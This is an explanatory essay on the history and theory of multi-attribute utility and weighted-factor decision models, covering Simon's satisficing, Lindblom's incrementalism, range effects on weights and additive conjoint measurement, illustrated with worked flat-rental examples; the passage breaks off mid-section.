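# Multi-attribute utility theory and its critics: the dispute over weighted-factor models of decision, 1950s to 1970s

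## Scoring options by weighted factors

Multi-attribute utility theory is the part of decision theory that deals with choices among options that differ in several respects. A person looking for a flat may care about rent, travel time and space, and a government looking for a power station site may care about cost, safety and damage to the landscape. The theory sets out when a single number for each option can represent such preferences, and how to calculate it. Its simplest form is the weighted-factor model, in which the decision-maker scores each option on each factor, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much the factor counts, and adds up the results. The option with the highest total ranks first.

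The theory took shape between the 1950s and 1976, when Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published its standard textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. During the same years, economists, psychologists and political scientists disputed whether people have weights at all, whether they add anything up when they choose, and whether a sum hides how one factor causes another. The method stayed in use despite these disputes. MacCrimmon's 1968 survey for the RAND Corporation, *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, listed applications to jobs, business investments, computers, military hardware and disarmament strategies. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) still counts the weighted sum among the most widely adopted methods in its field, because it is intuitive and easy to compute.

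### From Franklin's letter to a formula

In 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice about a job offer. Franklin replied by letter that he could not tell Priestley what to decide, only how. He himself would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, one for and one against, and fill them over three or four days as reasons occurred to him. He then judged the weight of each reason and struck out sets that seemed equal, such as one reason for and one against, or one for and two against. The reasons that remained showed him which side was stronger. Franklin called this "moral or prudential algebra", and conceded that nobody can weigh reasons with algebraic precision.

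Striking out reasons of equal weight, as Franklin's letter describes, gives the same answer as adding up each column and comparing the totals, so the method is already a form of addition. It does not use scores, however, because a reason is either on the sheet or off it. This suits a yes-or-no question better than a choice among ten flats at ten different rents. Cancelling also works only if a reason's weight does not depend on what else is on the sheet.

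Operations researchers, who applied mathematics to military and industrial planning, wanted something more exact. *The Theory of Value and the Science of Decision a Summary*, published in their American journal in the early 1950s, recommended the course of action with the largest expected value, found by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. This calculation requires a number for worth, and Churchman and Ackoff (1954) proposed a way to get one in *An Approximate Measure of Value*. They separated the efficiency of a course of action for an outcome from the importance of that outcome, and recommended the action with the greatest expected total of efficiency weighted by importance. They estimated importance from the decision-makers' actual or stated choices, and held that the method would work for any number of objectives and people.

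In the form that became familiar through a 1957 textbook by Churchman, Ackoff and Leonard Arnoff, the person first ranks the objectives, then gives the top one 100 and the others provisional numbers, say 60, 30 and 20. The person then checks the numbers by choosing between the top objective alone and the other three together. Someone who prefers the top one alone has to revise the numbers, because 60, 30 and 20 make 110. Similar comparisons follow further down the list until the numbers match the choices. Miller (1967), in *A Systematic Procedure for Assessing the Worth of Complex Alternatives*, extended this approach for the US Air Force and described the check as an explicit test of whether the weights add up. If two objectives are worth little apart and a great deal together, there may be no set of numbers that passes the test.

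Eckenrode (1965), in *Weighting Multiple Criteria*, compared the reliability and speed of this procedure and five other ways of collecting weights from experts. *Utility Theory Applied to Multivariable System Effectiveness Evaluation* applied a modified form of the consistency check to rankings by systems analysts and operational staff, then combined their estimates into one index.

### Three flats

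In modern notation the weighted sum is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + wₙvₙ

Each of the n terms belongs to one attribute, a measured factor on which the person compares the options. The score v is the option's value on that attribute, and w is the attribute's weight. The value function V numerically represents preferences among outcomes that are certain. Analysts usually score each attribute from 0 at the worst level to 100 at the best and make the weights sum to one. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) describe this convention in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*.

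Suppose a person is choosing among three flats and gives rent a weight of 0.5, commute 0.3 and size 0.2. The scores are in brackets. The size scale starts at 30 square metres, the smallest flat the person would consider.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 (100) | 60 minutes (0) | 55 m² (50) | 60 |
| B | $1,250 (50) | 30 minutes (60) | 60 m² (60) | 55 |
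| C | $1,500 (0) | 10 minutes (100) | 80 m² (100) | 50 |

Flat A's total is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 50, which makes 60, and A comes first.

People can sometimes choose without weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. They can reject a dominated option without deciding which attributes matter most, and identifying one requires no numbers, only a judgement of which level of each attribute is better. But as MacCrimmon points out, dominance usually leaves several options. Here it leaves all three, since A is the cheapest, C has the best commute and the most space, and B beats each of the others on at least one attribute.

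Flat A wins despite having the worst commute of the three because its rent is low. A rule that lets a strength on one attribute make up for a weakness on another is called compensatory. A person who refused any commute above 45 minutes would not be following such a rule, and would reject A however cheap it was. Compensatory rules can require some odd-looking judgements. MacCrimmon worked through a choice among three weapon systems, scored on a ten-point scale, in which delivery time had a weight of 0.10 and accuracy 0.25. A top score of 10 for delivery time then contributes as much as a below-average 4 for accuracy. MacCrimmon doubted whether a decision-maker could make such a judgement.

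Adding the terms is also a problem because it ignores how the attributes interact. In the same example, improving accuracy from very low to very high adds two points to a system's total, whether its explosive yield is very small or very large. But a huge warhead that misses may destroy little, as may a tiny one that hits, so accuracy and yield are valuable mainly in combination. MacCrimmon concluded that no rescaling could fix the totals as long as the analyst valued each attribute separately, and observed that users of the method seldom checked whether its conditions held. By then, mathematicians were working out exactly what those conditions were.

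### Why a weight needs a range

An attribute's weight sets how much a move from its worst to its best level counts compared with such moves on the other attributes. The weight of 0.5 on rent therefore applies to the range of rents among these flats, and does not mean that rent is half of what matters to this person. The full move on rent is $500 and is worth 50 points of the total, so a point is worth $10. The full move on commute, from 60 minutes to 10, is worth 30 points, or $300, and the full move on size is worth $200.

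Now suppose a fourth flat comes on the market at $2,000, with a commute and a size within the existing ranges. Flat C dominates it, being $500 cheaper and at least as good on the other two attributes, so nobody should want the new flat. But the rent scale now runs from $1,000 to $2,000, and A, B and C score 100, 75 and 50 on it. If the person keeps the old weights, the totals become 60 for A, 67.5 for B and 75 for C, so adding the fourth flat has reversed their order.

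Converting the points back into dollars shows what went wrong. With the rent weight still at 0.5 and the range doubled, a point is worth $20 instead of $10. C costs $500 more than A. Its shorter commute and extra space are worth 40 points, which was $400 on the old scale and is $800 on the new one. By leaving the weights unchanged, the person has unintentionally halved the value of each dollar relative to commute and space.

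The cure is to double the weight of rent relative to the others. The weights then stand in the ratio 1.0 to 0.3 to 0.2, or about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13 once they sum to one again. The totals become 73.3, 70 and 66.7, and A is back in front. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the general rule. If the range of an attribute, measured in value, grows by a factor T, its weight must grow by the same factor before the analyst rescales all the weights to sum to one:

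new w₁ = Tw₁ / (Tw₁ + 1 − w₁)

For the flats, T is 2, which gives 1 / 1.5. T is measured in value, so it equals the ratio of the dollar ranges only if each dollar of rent counts the same. If the step from $1,500 to $2,000 would hurt someone far more than the step from $1,000 to $1,500, T would be larger than 2 for that person.

People do not make this correction unprompted, and most fail to make it when prompted. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant, then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for the weights again. The students were told to take ranges into account. Twenty gave usable answers, and of their 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, about what chance would give, and one was correct. Since the required changes were mostly small, the experimenters tried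 again with a much easier problem, which had three cars and two attributes, and doubled the fuel mileage of every car. The starting weights favoured mileage over the weight of the car by 2 to 1, so the right answer was 4 to 1. Of 34 students asked whether the weights should change at all, 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. Another 35 were told that a change was necessary, and only seven of them moved the weights the right way.

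Later experiments point in the same direction. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little for the range under both methods tested, though the shortfall was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated ratios directly. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. A likely reason, which Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest, is the word "importance". When people say that money is always the most important consideration, they are describing a general priority of theirs that doesn't depend on which flats are on offer.

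The students' faulty weights changed the top option in only three of the 40 cases in the first experiment. Faulty weights are more likely to change which flat comes first, because the flats' totals are close together and the range doubles.

### What people should do, what they do, and what helps

Students cannot handle the weights in a weighted sum. Whether this counts against the sum depends on what the sum is for.

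The experiments have no bearing on the normative question of what coherent preferences require. A person whose preferences fit the weighted sum, and who values $500 the same before and after the fourth flat appears, must double the weight of rent, whatever students in a laboratory do. The experiments bear indirectly on the descriptive question of how people choose, since they recorded how people assign weights, and a person may choose sensibly among flats without being able to state a single weight. The results matter a good deal for the prescriptive question of what helps people decide, given the abilities they have. If a procedure asks only how important each factor is, the numbers it collects will often not be the weights the formula requires. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (1993) surveyed such findings because of their importance for prescriptive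 work.

MacCrimmon drew part of this distinction in 1968, when he asked both how people make such choices and how they should, then dealt only with the second question. Others separated the two questions less carefully. *Utility Measurement in Public Health Decision Making* reports a use of Churchman and Ackoff's method to measure the objectives of officials in a large public health agency that was distributing a federal grant. According to the paper, comparing the model's best allocation with the one the agency had already chosen tended to support the hypothesis that officials chose as if they were maximising expected utility. The comparison is weak evidence of how the officials reached their decision, because quite different rules can lead to similar allocations, and it is no evidence that the allocation was good.

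Miller's experiment addressed the prescriptive question more directly. Sixty participants in a training course at an air base, most of them experienced in choosing among complex alternatives, each had to pick four teammates from six candidates for a competitive computer game. Twenty used a full procedure of listing criteria, weighting them and scoring the 15 possible teams. Another 20 stopped after listing criteria and choosing measures, and the remaining 20 received information about the candidates but no guidance. Participants judged the full procedure best, and those who had learned it were more inclined to use it again during the game. Comparing the calculated totals with their gut preferences helped them most in deciding. They had persistent trouble with the idea of independence among criteria, which adding up the scores requires. Miller's conclusions concern clarity, confidence and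 satisfaction, which are useful to a decision-maker, but they do not establish that the teams played any better.

Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that real people have neither the information nor the computing capacity to evaluate every option in this way. His objection came a year after Churchman and Ackoff's paper and 21 years before Keeney and Raiffa's textbook, when the theory of weighted sums was still unfinished. There was a working procedure for choosing weights, but no one had yet proved when a person's preferences would allow the results to be added.

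## 1955 to 1959: Simon and Lindblom doubt that people have weights to use

Herbert Simon began to doubt the textbook account of choice during a field study in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The heads of the school board and the public works department, which ran the city's playgrounds together, kept quarrelling over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising play. According to the textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use and moved money towards the better one. As Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), they could not do this because nobody could measure what either kind of spending produced. The officials also disagreed about what a playground was, with one picturing a green space in a grey city and the other a place where children played under adult guidance.

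Simon took up the puzzle in a 1947 book on administration and developed a formal theory from it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). There he listed what economists assumed about a rational person. Such a person knows every outcome that each option might have, can attach a payoff to each outcome, and can judge whether either of two outcomes is better or both are equally good. Unless the person assumes the worst, they also know which outcome will follow or how probable each one is. Simon called this global rationality, and saw no evidence that people make these calculations, or could make them, in complex choices. He wanted to replace it with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people have, which he later named bounded rationality.

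Simon acknowledged that he relied on introspection and what he called "casual empiricism". He conceded that the unconscious might calculate better than the conscious mind, and he did not suggest that people always use his simplifications.

### Good enough

Simon's simplest change was to let payoffs take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would then count the same, although any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon defended the simplification by noting that a seller often receives offers one at a time and has to answer each before seeing the next, so the seller doesn't get to choose between the two prices. And if extra money adds little to a person's satisfaction beyond some point, two values approximate the true payoffs well enough.

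Simon used chess to show that two-valued payoffs save a great deal of work. A player starts with a rough idea of which positions are clearly won, picks a move that might lead to one of them, and explores the opponent's replies. If a reply spoils the win, the player tries a different move. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but when Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each. Two positions are thin evidence, but research on expert players supports the result. Simon reported in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move.

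The chess estimate shows that working out where each move leads overwhelms the player, but it does not count against the weighted sum itself. A person choosing a flat has much less to work out, and scoring 100 flats on ten attributes takes 1,000 multiplications, an afternoon's work with a desk calculator. Simon's objection to weights is separate from his point about computation.

### Apples and oranges

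That objection concerns options that serve several values at once. Simon's example was a person comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. He said these values may have no common denominator. The example appears in his 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* for the RAND Corporation, a year before Churchman and Ackoff published their method of estimating weights, so he did not devise it as an answer to them.

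Simon proposed to leave the values apart. Each outcome s has a list of payoffs, V₁(s), V₂(s) and so on, one for each value. Each value also has an aspiration level k, the level at or above which the person counts it as satisfactory. An outcome is acceptable if

Vᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for every i

and an option is acceptable if all its possible outcomes are. Nothing in the rule compares one value with another. Simon pointed out that it also works for a group, with one payoff and one minimum for each member.

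Here is the rule applied to the three flats from the previous section, under four sets of aspiration levels.

| Rent at most | Commute at most | Size at least | Flats that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 | 45 minutes | 50 m² | B |
| $1,200 | 45 minutes | 50 m² | none |
| $1,200 | 60 minutes | 50 m² | A |
| $1,500 | 45 minutes | 50 m² | B and C |

With the levels in the top row, the person chooses flat B, which ranked second to A on the weighted sum. A's low rent cannot make up for its hour-long commute, so the rule is not compensatory. The person also chooses without saying how many dollars a minute of travel is worth.

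Two flats, B and C, pass in the bottom row. Simon argued that people usually examine options one after another and take the first satisfactory one, so the person rents whichever of the two comes up first. Sometimes circumstances fix the order, as when buyers make offers for a house, but sometimes nobody can predict it. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate, and Simon conceded that he had no theory of which one the player would find first.

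No flat passes in the second row. Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. The person might accept a longer commute and take A, or pay another $50 in rent and take B. A more persistent person would keep the levels and look in other parts of town. Simon had seen a similar search for new options when he gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring a large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to accept only the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

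This led to Simon's central claim that people generally do not know how much effort it takes to find further options, and lack "a set of weights" for comparing an option's payoffs on different values. The claim concerns what is in people's minds when they start to choose, but Simon offered no experiment to support it.

### Surroundings that make choice easier

Simon's 1955 paper dealt with the chooser, and he promised a sequel on the environment. The sequel appeared in *Psychological Review* in 1956 and introduced the word "satisficing" for taking the first option found that meets the chooser's aspiration levels. Simon showed in it that an organism with very limited mental abilities can survive by satisficing, provided its rule suits its surroundings, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs explain in *Satisficing* (2022). Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the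 environment among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality.

An animal's surroundings affect how well it can survive without planning. Suppose an animal has a one in ten chance of finding food at each move and can last 50 moves between meals. If it wanders about and eats whatever it finds, its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it would gain almost nothing by planning the best route. If the chance of finding food is one in a hundred, the same animal starves about 60% of the time.

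Roy Radner, an economist at Berkeley, later proved a related result for managers with several activities to look after. *Satisficing* (1975) describes a model in which an activity tends to improve while the manager works on it and to decline while the manager is busy elsewhere. Under a policy of "putting out fires", the manager always attends to whichever activity is doing worst. Radner reports that if any policy gives the activities a chance of surviving indefinitely, this one does too. The manager needs a common scale to see which activity is doing worst, but doesn't need weights for how much of one activity's success would make up for another's failure. The result covers only whether survival is possible, and a different policy might make survival more likely or bring faster growth.

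### Lindblom's official

Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, argued against setting weights in advance when making government policy. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), he imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. The recommended method required the official to list every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each was worth a given amount of any other. The official would then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing controls, and choose the one that achieved the most value overall.

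In practice, Lindblom argued, the official would aim at steady prices, keep one or two other goals such as employment in mind, and ignore the rest. The official would consider a few familiar policies and predict their effects from experience with similar small steps. One policy might offer stable prices at some risk of unemployment, and another less stable prices with less of that risk. The official would not have ranked the two goals beforehand, and would choose between goals and between means at the same time by picking a policy. The official would expect to repeat the process as conditions and aspirations changed.

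Lindblom had a political reason, as well as a cognitive one, for staying close to existing policy. In the section "Relevance as Well as Realism", he observed that democracies change policy almost entirely by small adjustments and that the main American parties agree on fundamentals. An analysis of sweeping alternatives would therefore be of little use to anyone in office. In *Incrementalism*, a later assessment, Bendor judges that Lindblom's critique of the comprehensive method has held up well.

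Lindblom's official can express preferences that help determine weights, which Simon's job seeker seems less able to do. If the official prefers 2% inflation with 6% unemployment to 4% inflation with 5% unemployment, two points of inflation matter more to this official than one point of unemployment. If the official also prefers 4% inflation with 5% unemployment to 3% inflation with 6% unemployment, one point of inflation matters less than one point of unemployment. If each point counts the same throughout this range, a point of unemployment is worth between one and two points of inflation. The official started without weights, but these choices give approximate ones, which further choices would make more precise.

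### Is satisficing only optimal search?

Many economists thought they could incorporate Simon's theory without giving up maximisation. Looking at more flats takes time and money, so a person who stops at a good one may still be maximising once these are counted. George Stigler set out an influential version of this argument in 1961, using the example of buying a used car.

Simon had conceded in 1955 that if a person could measure payoffs and the cost of finding options in money or utility, a weighted sum of the two would rank everything, and one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. In an appendix he worked out the case of a seller who knows how likely each offer is on each future day. The seller should accept any offer above the price he can expect if he waits. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that it is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and that the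 seller must sell by the last day. The last offer will average $15,000, so on the day before he should accept anything above that. One day earlier, the threshold is $16,250. Simon pointed out that to do this the seller must know almost everything about the offers to come. He thought a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

Radner describes another case in which the best policy is an aspiration level. Suppose that the weighted totals of flats on the market are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that the person knows this, and that each viewing costs the equivalent of 2 points. For someone who has found a flat scoring k, one more viewing brings a better one with probability (100 − k)/100, and the average improvement is then (100 − k)/2. The expected gain from a further viewing is therefore

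(100 − k)² / 200

which equals the cost of 2 when k is 80. The person should keep looking until a flat scores at least 80, which takes five viewings on average. If a viewing costs 8 points, the level drops to 60.

This is satisficing in form, but the aspiration level applies to the flat's total, which the person needs weights to calculate. Simon's rule for several values sets a separate level for each value because he thought there was no total. Search costs can explain why someone stops looking, but not how someone without weights compares rent with travel time.

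In 1976 Simon granted that one can formally treat satisficing as optimising by adding a cost of computation, but held that the real task had become finding a workable procedure for reaching reasonable choices. In his Nobel lecture he added that the new theories made matters worse for the decision-maker, who now has to work out the costs and benefits of calculating as well. Radner saw the same regress and argued that one can try to optimise the search, and then the planning of the search, but at some level it is no longer fruitful to assume that people are optimising. He also noted that in some fairly simple search problems the best policy does not use an aspiration level, even one that changes with what the searcher has seen.

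The economists' reply is sound when the person choosing has the numbers. A firm that hires hundreds of people a year may well know how applicants vary and what an interview costs, and it should use that knowledge. Someone looking for a flat in an unfamiliar city doesn't know how flats vary or what another viewing will cost. Simon allowed that such a person might reach the same result in the long run if their aspiration levels adapted to experience.

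### What satisficing can cost

A satisficer may miss a much better option. Suppose the person with the top row of aspiration levels views flat B and signs the lease. The next flat on the agent's list has the same $1,250 rent as B, but flat C's ten-minute commute and 80 square metres. It dominates B, so the person has lost out whatever their weights. On the weights used earlier, the loss is 20 points, or $200 a month. The rule can also reject an excellent flat because its rent is $10 above the limit.

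How serious this problem is depends on where the aspiration levels come from, and in 1955 Simon had only a rough account of how they move. Later work has supplied some answers. Artinger and colleagues discuss a well-known puzzle in which options arrive in random order, the chooser cannot go back to an earlier one, and only picking the best option counts as success. The best policy is to pass over the first 37%, using them only to set the aspiration level, and then take the first option that is better than all of them.

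Artinger and colleagues also describe a study of online used-car dealers. Nearly all of the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold, much as Simon had expected the house seller to do. The interval was shorter in densely populated areas with more competition. Dealers sometimes priced two almost identical cars differently because one had been on sale longer. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but only Simon's rule predicted how dealers changed their prices over time.

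In a laboratory experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), which the same review covers, people worked out the value of each option from positive and negative numbers and could change their choice as they went. They moved from worse options to better ones and stopped once they found one above an aspiration level. In other experiments, people who could learn from experience came close to the optimal stopping rule. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the options, outcomes and probabilities are known, but can do better when nobody can list the outcomes in advance or when the problem is too large to solve.

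However, the dealers were adjusting a single price, and the numbers in the experiment were all on one scale, so neither group had to weigh one attribute against another. These studies are good evidence that people stop at an aspiration level, but they don't show whether people can weigh salary against climate.

The theory is hard to test because almost any single choice is compatible with satisficing. Someone who takes flat C may have had generous limits and seen C first. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, suggest that this vagueness is one reason mainstream economists were slow to take up Simon's ideas. Formal models have since made the theory more precise. In Papi's (2012) model, a person goes through batches of options in sequence and takes one that beats a reference point. If none does, the person takes the best option seen. An observer might see the whole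 sequence, only the first batch, or none of it, and Papi works out what the model implies for each case. In Tyson's (2021) model, people satisfice because they cannot fully perceive their own preferences.

### Finding weights and making them

Even if Simon was right that people start without weights, they may still be able to acquire them. Churchman and Ackoff's trial-and-error procedure would be unnecessary if people already had weights to report. Simon's remark is a fair objection to an economist who predicts behaviour from weights people are assumed to have, but a weaker one to an analyst who offers to help them work some out.

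The Milwaukee quarrel is a poor example of missing weights. Simon remembered that the two officials seemed to agree on the objectives of the recreation programme. But they had no way to tell how much a dollar spent on upkeep or supervision contributed to those objectives, and neither weights nor aspiration levels would have helped them find out.

Simon used formal models himself and helped to build one for planning factory production. In his Nobel lecture he described two ways of settling for a good enough decision: finding the best option in a simplified picture of the world, or finding a satisfactory one in a more realistic picture. He saw no general reason to prefer either. His factory model was of the first kind, and so is a weighted sum with rough weights, which gives up some realism about values in order to compare every option. Someone who uses separate aspiration levels keeps the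 values apart but may miss a better option.

Whether the simplification is acceptable depends on how consistent the person's choices are. If the choices Lindblom's official makes among policies fit a steady rate of exchange between inflation and unemployment, an analyst can work out that rate and apply it to policies the official has not yet considered. The analyst cannot do this if the choices keep contradicting one another, because no single rate fits them.

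## 1960 to 1971: what must be true of preferences for a sum to represent them

An analyst can recover a person's weights from their choices only if some set of weights fits those choices. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved when such a set exists. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published an independent proof in 1964. Luce then joined David Krantz, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky to generalize the results in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). The theory is called additive conjoint measurement because it measures several attributes together by trading one off against another.

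According to the later survey *Representational Measurement Theory*, Debreu wanted to show economists how to derive numerical utilities from indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a person likes equally. Luce and Tukey's paper answered a 1940 British scientific commission, most of whose members had declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible, as Narens and Luce (1986) recount in *Measurement*. Physicists can lay two rods end to end and check that the lengths add up, but the commission found no such operation for sensations. Nor is there one for measuring how much a person values commutes or floor space. Luce and Tukey showed that trade-offs can be used for measurement instead.

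The aim is to find a function f for each attribute such that

x ≿ y exactly when f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ f₁(y₁) + ... + fₙ(yₙ)

Here x and y are options, x₁ is the level of x on attribute 1, and x ≿ y means that the person finds x at least as good as y. The person finds x better if x ≻ y, and finds the two equally good if x ~ y. Each f is a weight multiplied by a score, so f₁ is the w₁v₁ of the earlier formula. An observer can see only the preferences on the left. The theorems give the conditions those preferences must meet for the numbers on the right to exist.

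### Order and independence

Of any two totals, one is at least as large as the other, and totals cannot run in a circle. If totals represent a person's preferences, the preferences must therefore be complete and transitive:

x ≿ y or y ≿ x

if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z

Both conditions are idealisations. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, recall a well-known example of a row of coffee cups, each with imperceptibly more sugar than the one before. A person may find every cup as good as its neighbour and still prefer the first to the last, which violates transitivity. Experiments at the end of the 1960s began to test whether people also violate it when they can tell the options apart.

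Preferential independence is a stronger demand. It means that preferences over some attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. If a and b are two sets of levels on some of the attributes, and p and q are two sets of levels on all the rest, then

(a, p) ≿ (b, p) exactly when (a, q) ≿ (b, q)

A sum guarantees this, because the terms for p are the same on both sides and cancel, and so do the terms for q.

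Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a failure is a meal with two attributes, the main course and the wine. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish:

(beef, red) ≻ (beef, white)

(fish, white) ≻ (fish, red)

Red wine must have a higher score than white to fit the preference about beef, but a lower one to fit the preference about fish, so no choice of scores or weights can satisfy both. A sum also can't represent the preferences of a person who likes pizza better than steak but also likes variety. This person would rather follow pizza with steak than with more pizza, and steak with pizza than with more steak.

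Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame such failures on badly chosen attributes. If the diner cares about how well the wine suits the food, the analyst can score the dish and the match instead of the dish and the colour. This is often good advice, but it requires the analyst to know about the interaction before choosing the attributes. Somebody also has to judge the match by considering the dish and the wine together, which is the kind of judgement the method was supposed to break up. In the extreme case, an analyst could use a single attribute called "overall merit", and independence could never fail.

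A sum can represent preferences only if preferential independence holds for pairs and larger groups of attributes as well as for single ones, so checking the attributes one at a time can miss a violation. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, give an example from their own preferences about where to live. They always preferred a farm over a city apartment, a 20-minute drive to work over an hour's drive, and a home near a high-speed transit line over one without it. With the transit line nearby, they ranked the farm with the hour's drive above the apartment with the short drive. Without it, they ranked the apartment higher because the long drive mattered more. The trade-off between home and drive depended on the transit line, even though their preferences on each attribute never changed direction.

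### Nine flats that no sum fits

With only two attributes, no third attribute can affect the trade-off between them, so preferential independence requires only that a person rank the levels of each attribute in the same order whatever the level of the other. The table shows one person's ranking of nine flats that differ only in size and commute, from 0 (worst) to 8 (best).

| Size | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
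|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m² | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 55 m² | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 80 m² | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so preferential independence holds, but no sum fits them. The person ranks the 30 m² flat with a 30-minute commute (2) above the 55 m² flat with a 60-minute commute (1). On any additive scale, cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 30 must therefore be worth more than going from 30 m² to 55. The person also ranks the 55 m² flat with a 10-minute commute (7) above the 80 m² flat with a 30-minute commute (6), so cutting the commute from 30 minutes to 10 must be worth more than going from 55 m² to 80. Together, these comparisons imply that cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 10 is worth more than going from 30 m² to 80. The smallest flat with the shortest commute should then rank above the largest flat with the longest, but the person ranks the first 4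 and the second 5.

The condition that rules out such a table is double cancellation. For any sizes a, b and c and any commutes p, q and r,

if (a, q) ≿ (b, p) and (b, r) ≿ (c, q), then (a, r) ≿ (c, p)

In the table, a, b and c are the three sizes from smallest to largest, and p, q and r are the commutes from longest to shortest. When we add the two inequalities between totals, b and q appear on both sides and cancel.

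Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, show the difference graphically. For the flats, the graph would have one curve of value against size for each commute. The value function is a sum exactly when every curve is a copy of the others, moved straight up or down. Preferential independence keeps the curves from crossing, but the gaps between them can still widen and narrow. An analyst can sometimes even out the gaps by stretching the value scale, but no amount of stretching will even them out for these nine flats.

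Larger tables can satisfy double cancellation and still have no sum that fits. Dana Scott and Tversky each published a complete set of conditions for finite tables in 1964. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, points out that the set is infinite, so there is no straightforward way to test it. Testing one particular table is easier. Each stated preference becomes an inequality between unknown scores, and linear programming can find scores that satisfy all the inequalities or establish that there are none.

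### A scale built from equal trade-offs

One can measure a table's length by laying copies of a short rod along it and counting them. Measurement theorists call such a row of equal lengths a standard sequence. Conjoint measurement builds a standard sequence from preferences by finding steps in one attribute that each offset the same fixed change in another.

Suppose the measuring rod is a cut in rent from $1,500 to $1,400, and all the flats have 30 m². The analyst asks what commute would make a $1,500 flat as good as a $1,400 flat with a 60-minute commute. The person says 48 minutes. The analyst then asks the same question with 48 minutes in place of 60, and continues with each new answer.

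| Commute at $1,400 | Equally good commute at $1,500 | Value of the shorter commute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 48 minutes | 1 |
| 48 minutes | 33 minutes | 2 |
| 33 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |

Each step from one commute to the next offsets the same $100, so each step has the same value on an additive scale. If the 60-minute commute is set at 0, the other three have values of 1, 2 and 3. For this person, the first 12 minutes saved are worth as much as the last 23, whereas the scores for the three flats in the first section assumed that every minute counts the same. Interpolating between the measured points gives a half-hour commute a score of about 71 out of 100, instead of the 60 it gets under that assumption.

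The procedure depends on there being a commute that balances the difference in rent exactly. The theorems secure this by assuming restricted solvability. For any option x and any levels a and b of one attribute, with the others fixed at p,

if (a, p) ≿ x ≿ (b, p), then (c, p) ~ x for some level c

Under the restricted condition, if one level makes the flat at least as good as x and another makes it no better than x, some level makes it exactly as good. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the restriction with a firm comparing an investment in software with one in the cocaine trade. An unrestricted condition would require some profit large enough to make up for the damage to the firm's reputation. The restricted condition allows that no profit would be enough.

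Solvability is a reasonable approximation for commutes and rents, which come in fine steps, but not for the number of rooms, since, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales note, a flat cannot have 2.4 rooms. A person's preferences may fit a sum even without solvability. It is an assumption about how many levels are available, made to complete the proof, and later theorems require it for only some of the attributes.

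The counting also has to come to an end. If c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the steps of a standard sequence, the Archimedean condition is that

if b ≻ cₖ ≻ a for every k, then the sequence has finitely many steps

where a and b are fixed levels of the same attribute. Each step adds the same positive amount to the total, so infinitely many steps would exceed any finite value. The condition rules out one improvement being infinitely more valuable than another.

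Once the commute has a scale, its first step can be used to measure rent. The analyst asks what rent with a 60-minute commute would be as good as $1,400 with a 48-minute commute. If the answer is $1,300, and the following answers are $1,200, $1,100 and $1,000, then rent has five equal steps between $1,500 and $1,000.

So far the answers have only built the scales. They also imply a preference that the analyst has not yet asked about. A flat at $1,300 with a 48-minute commute has a total of 2 + 1, and one at $1,400 with a 33-minute commute has a total of 1 + 2, so the person should find them equally good. With only two attributes, nothing assumed so far guarantees it. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that the proof needs one more assumption at this point, the Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation with "equally good" in place of "at least as good":

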